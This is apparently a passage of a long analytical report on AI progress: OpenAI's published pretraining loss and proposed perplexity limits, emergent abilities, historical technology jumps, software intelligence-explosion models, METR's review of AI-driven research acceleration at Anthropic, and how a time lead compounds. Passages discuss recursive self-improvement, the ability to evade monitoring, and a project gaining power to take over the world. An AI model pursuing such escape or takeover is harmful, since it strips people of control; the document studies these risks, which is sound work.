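The sharpest bend of all is in pretraining loss. In the first stage of its training a language model learns to predict text. For each token, or small piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

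Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of an $N$-token text that the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is $e^L$, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

AI companies almost never publish their models' loss. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published it for the company's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to about 47% with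 the model that did the mathematics, which is a small change for such a large difference in what the models can do.

Two days later, METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out one internal OpenAI model (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

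In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the model it finished around March 2026 put two years of delayed research to work at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that model similarly. The company also had spare computing power, so it could follow up quickly with larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. From GPT-4 to late 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only about double the old rate.

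The bend may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. That data came from OpenAI's own code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. However, Ivanov measured the losses of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice of material made little difference to the results.

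I find gw's account the most natural reading of the 2026 bend, although it isn't proven.

If it is right, a company can unintentionally store up progress and then release it all at once, which its rivals would see as a sudden leap. But they would have no reason to expect such rapid progress to last, because the delayed research eventually runs out.

### Proposals to limit loss

Pachocki published the curve to propose a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so loss tracks what matters most. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*,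 reports that companies would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not propose a value for the first limit.

On 30 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they gave no figure for the first limit and did not say who would check that companies obey it.

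Loss is a poor scale for setting a limit relative to human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed the human level years ago, long before it could do most people's jobs. Developers would need other evidence to work out which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over people.

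Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code, so a company can make a model far more capable without lowering its loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which rank in the same order on Epoch's public scores.

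| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, which is well over a year of progress at Epoch's current rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also have almost equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

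Kaplan also objected that companies can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

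By Ivanov's figures, across 19 open reasoning models, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on loss could cut the speed of progress by about half at most.

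A limit might create the kind of gap that the lead argument needs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the proposal on balance, but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. A company that broke the agreement could then use them all and very quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. A rival that stole the algorithms could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better pretraining as well as the training runs.

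### Smooth scores and abrupt abilities

So far, general measures of capability have mostly changed smoothly, though the rate has sometimes shifted. But the argument that a leader could stop its rivals depends on a jump in what the leader can do to them, and that jump could come from one or two abilities that hardly affect an average.

Researchers have had a version of this dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored close to zero and models above a certain size suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps often resulted from how the answers were scored. For example, if a five-digit answer gets credit only when every digit is right, models that get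 each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time will get full marks 3%, 17% and 59% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score appears to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under only two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

That explains many of the jumps, but possibly not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

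Gradual improvement in a skill can also produce an abrupt rise in the power it gives, which makes the mirage argument less reassuring. Someone who needs a sum wants the whole answer, and an attacker needs the whole attack to work. If an operation has 50 steps and each one must succeed, an AI system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete the operation 22% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%.

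The usual measures give little information about reliability. METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, because an accurate figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, but a model could still be unreliable at much of what it sometimes manages to do. That probably matters, because a government that tries to disable a rival's data centres may get only one attempt.

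The 50-step calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real ones aren't. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. So a small improvement would make no difference to some attacks, while others would succeed nearly every time once a model could manage the one hard step. Such a jump on a few tasks would barely change the average.

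Nobody has been good at predicting where particular abilities will appear. When OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People had the same argument about GPT-3 in an online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. One participant thought ordinary progress would have reached the same point in a year or two. Another answered that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard text.

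Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a jump in one dangerous ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, which means turning known weaknesses into working attacks. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Seven months is a lot in a contest where Anthropic estimates the American lead at "at least several months". But the jump was in one part of one skill, and it is far smaller than the gap between an expert and a superintelligence.

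A high general score doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI has a short history, but other technologies can help show how often jumps happen. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, looked at 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers projected the past rate of progress forward and calculated how many years ahead of that projection each new record was. By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 others with smaller or less certain effects.

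We can't turn these figures into a simple probability of a jump in AI. The researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a jump, which makes jumps look more common than they are. Some events also affected several trends, and some trends jumped more than once. It is fair to conclude that large jumps are uncommon but do happen, including in technologies that matter in war. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram.

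The ten large cases had different causes. Nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors of 1987 relied on newly discovered physics. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was so far ahead of other ships mainly because its builders decided to make a far bigger one. AI could also jump because of a new idea or because a company suddenly spends much more than anyone has before. A jump from spending is easier for a rival to see coming, since data centres take a long time to build.

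By this standard, AI's recent departures from trend are modest. Mythos was seven months ahead of trend at one skill, and OpenAI's steep run in 2026 made as much progress in loss in nine months as had earlier taken about five years. The large jumps AI Impacts identified were more than a hundred years ahead of trend. But this comparison makes AI progress look smoother than it is, because the AI trend is so fast. Being a century ahead of a slow trend in shipbuilding may be a smaller change than being two years ahead of the current trend in AI.

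### Above the human level

Measuring jumps in months or years avoids a problem with capability scales. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Four successive doublings of a time horizon form a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steep curve on an ordinary one, and neither chart is more correct than the other. So even if progress from 150 to 160 points was smooth, we can infer little about whether the 160-point model could overpower the 150-point one.

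All three measures also become less informative as AI approaches superintelligence, and nobody has calibrated any of them above the human level. In Epoch's formula, a model that gets everything right on every test could have any capability above the hardest test's difficulty. METR needs people to finish a task or estimate how long it would take them, so it can't assign a time to a problem that no human could ever solve. Its baselines also come from individuals, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform large organisations.

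Loss has a different problem, which Pachocki lists among the proposal's difficulties. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall below a certain floor, and no one knows where that floor is. The abilities that separate a near-superintelligent system from a superintelligent one might all appear as loss falls the last small amount toward the floor, so two models with almost the same loss could differ enormously in ability. Those abilities could just as well come from reinforcement learning and never show up in the loss.

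Even a measure that could detect a break would need to do so early enough for someone to act. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and its public page covers only models already on the market. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Outsiders can compare only the shape of Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's, not the values, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A leader whose unreleased model crossed a threshold could know months before its rivals had any public score.

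## Self-improving AI research and the speed of the final stretch

Some of the recent acceleration in AI may come from AI itself. Developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next model. If this help keeps growing, AI could go from expert level to superintelligence within months, even though no single step is large. This is the main reason people give for expecting a gap in time. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

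### The software feedback loop

Software efficiency is how much performance a developer can get from a given set of chips. It doubles when the same performance takes half the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold for recent models, which means it has doubled every five to eight months.

Suppose that AI systems do the research. They write the code, propose changes to the training method, run the experiments and interpret the results. Some of the changes work and raise software efficiency. The developer can then run more copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, or train better ones, and this stronger workforce looks for the next improvement. This loop might run in months because it doesn't require new chips. A loop that depended on new chip factories could hardly run that fast, since they take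 years to build.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard model of this contest. If $A$ is software efficiency and $E$ is research effort, then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

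The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much adding effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

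Consider first a period in which people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate $g_E$. Software efficiency then settles at a steady growth rate $g_A$. The right side of the equation can stay constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ grow equally fast, so $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$ and

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_E} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (When effort grows exponentially, its running total grows at the same rate.)

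Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting $A$ in place of $E$ makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The time needed to go from $A$ to $2A$ is then

$$T(A) = \int_A^{2A} \frac{da}{k\,a^{1+\lambda-\beta}} \;\propto\; A^{\beta-\lambda}$$

The next doubling starts from $2A$, so it takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. If $r$ is above 1, $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and each doubling is quicker than the one before, while if $r$ is below 1, each is slower.

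The table sets $\beta = 1$, so that $\lambda$ equals $r$, and counts time in units of the first doubling.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 times as long | the same | 0.87 times as long |
| Time for 5 doublings | 7.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Time for 14 doublings | 75 | 14 | 6.6 |

The fast case takes about half as long as the slow one over five doublings, and less than a tenth as long over 14, after which the same chips could run about 16,000 times as many copies of a given model. So $r$ matters more the further superintelligence is from expert-level AI.

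At $r = 1.2$, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 times the length of the first one. This is called hyperbolic growth, because the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Ray Solomonoff first discussed it for self-improving AI in 1985. No real system can follow the curve to the end. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend it into an S-shape well before that, though nobody knows at what point.

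AI systems with $r$ just below 1 and just above 1 are almost identical, and they progress at almost the same pace for quite a while. Five doublings take 5.07 times as long as the first at $r = 0.99$, and 4.93 times as long at $r = 1.01$. Passing 1 changes whether progress slows or accelerates from then on, but it doesn't produce a jump in capability, so a leader that passed it would have no new power over anyone that day.

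Two projects with the same $r$ can also accelerate at different rates. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and five doublings together take 4.4 times as long as the first, instead of 3.9 times.

Five doublings of software efficiency would add roughly 25 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, if the past relationship between effective compute and the index held. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that effective compute, which combines better software with more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. The index has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly five points. Five doublings would then be a big advance, but it isn't obvious that they would take a system from matching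 top experts to outperforming whole organisations of them.

### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has worked on most of the recent estimates. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that $r$ may well be above 1, so full automation of AI research could start a runaway loop without any additional chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden) then models how far and how fast such a loop would go. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI.

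The method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get $r$. If efficiency doubled every nine months while research effort doubled every twelve, $r$ would be 12/9, or about 1.3. Besiroglu and colleagues found values of roughly 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with wide margins of error. Chess programs and image classifiers have longer and cleaner records than large language models, but they are a different kind of software.

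It is also unclear whether estimates of $r$ are too high or too low. In the past, AI companies bought more chips as they hired more researchers. If an estimate counts only researchers as effort, some of the progress it attributes to them came from the extra experiments those chips allowed, so $r$ will look too high for a future in which the number of chips stays fixed. But measures of efficiency miss improvements that let a model do something new, which makes $r$ look too low.

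Davidson and Houlden estimate that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The loop soon peters out at the low end and is explosive at the high end. A range this wide supports little more than the claim that a software explosion could happen.

Davidson and Houlden treat the initial speed-up as a separate quantity. When AI takes over research, progress becomes faster at once, before any feedback, because there are more researchers and they work faster. They think this would multiply the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, with 8 as a central value.

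For a short stretch, the initial speed-up can matter more than $r$. Suppose people double software efficiency every 7.6 months and automation makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes a little under a month. Five doublings take under four months with $r = 1.2$ and about seven and a half months with $r = 0.7$. People working at the old pace would have needed more than three years. A gap in time can therefore exist even if $r$ is 1 or less, provided the initial speed-up is large enough and the distance to superintelligence is short enough.

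Overall, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They got these figures by sampling from ranges they chose using their own judgment. If the estimates are roughly right, the final stretch would be fast enough to look like a sudden jump from outside, but a leader would probably still need months to get through it.

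### Experiments need chips

The model above assumes that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. Many people in the field doubt this, because most ideas for improving AI fail and the only way to find out which ones work is to run experiments on scarce chips. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people had used would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

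Suppose we change the model so that effort depends equally on research labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$, giving $E = L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$. If the chips stay fixed and labour grows with $A$, effort grows only with $A^{1/2}$, and the loop accelerates only if $r$ is above 2. At $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, each doubling would take 1.32 times as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A developer whose training method has become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Then $C$ also grows with $A$, so effort is again proportional to $A$ and the threshold for $r$ returns to 1.

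The reply works if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, the experiments grow with the models, and better software doesn't let researchers run more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. But when they allowed for the size of frontier models, the two became complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

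If labour and compute are complements in AI research, a fixed supply of compute limits how much AI can speed up its own development. One simple formula for research effort is $E = 2LC/(L+C)$, where labour $L$ and compute $C$ both start at 1. Ten times as much labour raises effort from 1 to about 1.8, and unlimited labour can't raise it above 2. In that case, automating all research would at most double its pace until more chips arrived, and there would be no meaningful gap in time.

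Eth and Davidson also consider that training a new model from scratch takes months, which limits how often the loop can repeat. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training. A developer with software four times as efficient could train the same model in a quarter of the time, but couldn't also use that gain to train a better one. Developers can also improve models they have already trained. Eth and Davidson conclude that a runaway loop remains possible despite both obstacles.

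### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that supporters haven't produced enough evidence for the strong claim that growth would keep accelerating over a long period. He thinks growth may slow because good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process, and physical resources run out. He also points out that people have often needed exponentially more computing power to get roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

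Davidson and another philosopher, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, published a rejoinder in 2025. Thorstad's point about ideas is true but doesn't settle the question, because the model already includes it. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the growth in chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. People who doubt an explosion often cite this figure, but research effort doubled just over four times in that period while chip density doubled about 20 times, which makes $r$ about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's figures imply an $r$ of about a third. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't determine whether $r$ is above or below 1.

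The argument about linear gains is better. Software efficiency isn't the same as capability, and if each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed number of points on some capability scale, hyperbolic growth in efficiency produces much slower growth in capability. Capability would still accelerate, since the doublings come closer and closer together, but it would change less in a given number of months than you would expect from the efficiency figures.

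The singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad disputes, is also a stronger claim than the lead argument requires. It is the claim that growth keeps accelerating until machines are far beyond people. A leader might need only enough acceleration to get from near-superintelligence to superintelligence before a rival does, so frictions that stop growth after ten doublings could come too late to matter.

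### What counts as a slow takeoff

A "slow takeoff" often means something most readers would call very fast. In the 2018 essay mentioned earlier, Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown over such a period. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and to be transforming the economy by then.

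The definition is based on world output, so it is a poor measure of progress inside a single company's laboratory. Software there could improve enormously within a year while factories, farms and hospitals changed slowly, and world output might barely rise. But the reasoning behind the definition is directly relevant to the gap between highly capable AI and superintelligence. If AI that is mediocre at improving itself comes first, the leader and its followers will all have it for a while, and everyone will have some warning.

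*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a faster path. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives about nine months later, around the end of the year. Coding is automated well before research as a whole, because research also takes judgment about which experiments are worth running, which the group calls "research taste" in its later modelling. Research taste matters for the dispute over chips because a researcher with better taste wastes fewer experiments and gets more out of the same computing power. The group has revised its dates since 2025, but few other forecasts describe the steps between automated coding and superintelligence so explicitly.

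### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check whether the self-improvement loop had started. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best evidence so far, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

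Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

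The previous section mentioned that the scores might fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the slope also changed, because the newer, unreleased models keep to a steeper line. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is a common name for AI that helps to build its successors.) The public models alone could fit the same slope before and after the jump. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's data look more like a gap in time opening than a gap in capability.

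A faster pace alone doesn't show a feedback loop, since other things could have caused it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. New training methods are harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that people devised. Anthropic seems to have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, so its earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look faster by comparison.

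METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

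Readers also have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and might have wanted investors to hear that its technology improves itself. The public report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said a factor above 2 was plausible. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

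### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2024, though the company says this overstates the real gain. In a note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, researchers must be more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

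These numbers can be consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from both software and training compute. Since compute is growing no faster than before, software must be improving at more than twice its old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Genewein and colleagues' growth rates give about the same answer. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, the effect of labour alone must be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about 10.

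The match with the staff's own estimate of 12 is striking but not strong evidence, because the square comes from an assumption. If labour and chips are complements, as in the second formula, extra labour could never have more than doubled the rate of software progress. METR's central estimate, combined with Cotra's conversion, would already exceed that limit, though METR's lower estimates would not.

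Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that the speed-up METR measured is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Both extrapolations assume that the past year's trends will continue and intensify over the next year.

We can't infer from METR's doubling whether $r$ is above 1, because AI is doing a growing share of the research, which makes progress faster whatever $r$ is. That effect ends once AI does all the research, and $r$ determines what happens only after that. A one-off speed-up would also fade as the remaining improvements got harder, so if Anthropic has kept up the faster pace, the help it gets from AI has probably been growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration in the coming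 year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help settle the argument about chips.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's measure, the main result is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In Anthropic's usage, AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, than AI that collaborates with people (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

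The share of work left to people could shrink steadily while the pace of research rises very unevenly. If AI did its part instantly and people did theirs at the old speed, automating 90% of the work would make research ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast, unless chips held it back. Most of the speed-up would come from automating the last few tasks. Anthropic's 26% doesn't fit directly into this calculation, because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, but the arithmetic shows how a company could see only modest acceleration for years and then a great deal of it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and research there is almost fully automated by the end of that year.

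### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google measured the same thing at about the same time but found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI had automated some components of the work, but people were still involved.

Seven weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

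The two statements may not conflict. AI could have become much more useful at Google during the autumn, or it could have mainly helped turn one research advance into several products. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so a quick run of releases doesn't necessarily mean the underlying research has sped up. The October report is the better evidence because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with it.

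Google's result may differ from Anthropic's partly because Google assessed itself while outsiders assessed Anthropic, and METR's figure for Anthropic could be as low as 1.1. But if both results are about right, AI was doubling the pace of progress at one leading company in October 2026 while making little difference at another.

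## How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

If AI speeds up its own development, a six-month lead will be worth more, because the leader's systems will have improved more in those six months. A leader might therefore dominate without any sudden jump in capability, as long as it keeps its lead while progress speeds up, which is harder than it looks.

### Counting the doublings

Take two projects on the same exponential curve. Some measure of capability, such as software efficiency, doubles every $D$ months for both of them, but the follower is $L$ months behind. The leader has then completed $L/D$ doublings that the follower has yet to make, so its advantage is

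$$\frac{C_{\text{leader}}}{C_{\text{follower}}} = 2^{L/D}$$

where $C$ is the measured capability.

| Lead time | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |

When the doubling time of effective compute falls from twelve months to one, the advantage from a six-month lead grows from 1.4 times a rival's effective compute to 64 times. But if the lead has shrunk to one month by then, the advantage is only 2 times. The middle column is close to today's pace, if Genewein and colleagues are right that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

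A 64-fold advantage is six doublings. If each doubling is still worth roughly five points on Epoch's index, that adds about 30 points to a system's score, but it doesn't make the system 64 times as clever.

This ratio stays constant under steady exponential growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates the point with national economies. If the United States produces eight times as much as Britain and both grow at the same rate, it will still produce eight times as much in a hundred years. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio increases because the larger economy is always growing faster than the smaller one, even if the smaller one stays the same number of years behind.

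Acceleration doesn't last forever, though, and the lead shrinks while the follower finishes the fast period that the leader has already left. Suppose capability doubles every twelve months, then every month for one year, then every twelve months again, and the follower stays six months behind. The leader's advantage rises from 1.4 to 64 times during the first half of its fast year and stays there for the second half. Six months after that year ends, the advantage is back to 1.4 times. A leader that wanted to stop its rival would therefore have its full advantage for six months.

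### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could dominate even if progress is gradual and many projects contribute to it. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

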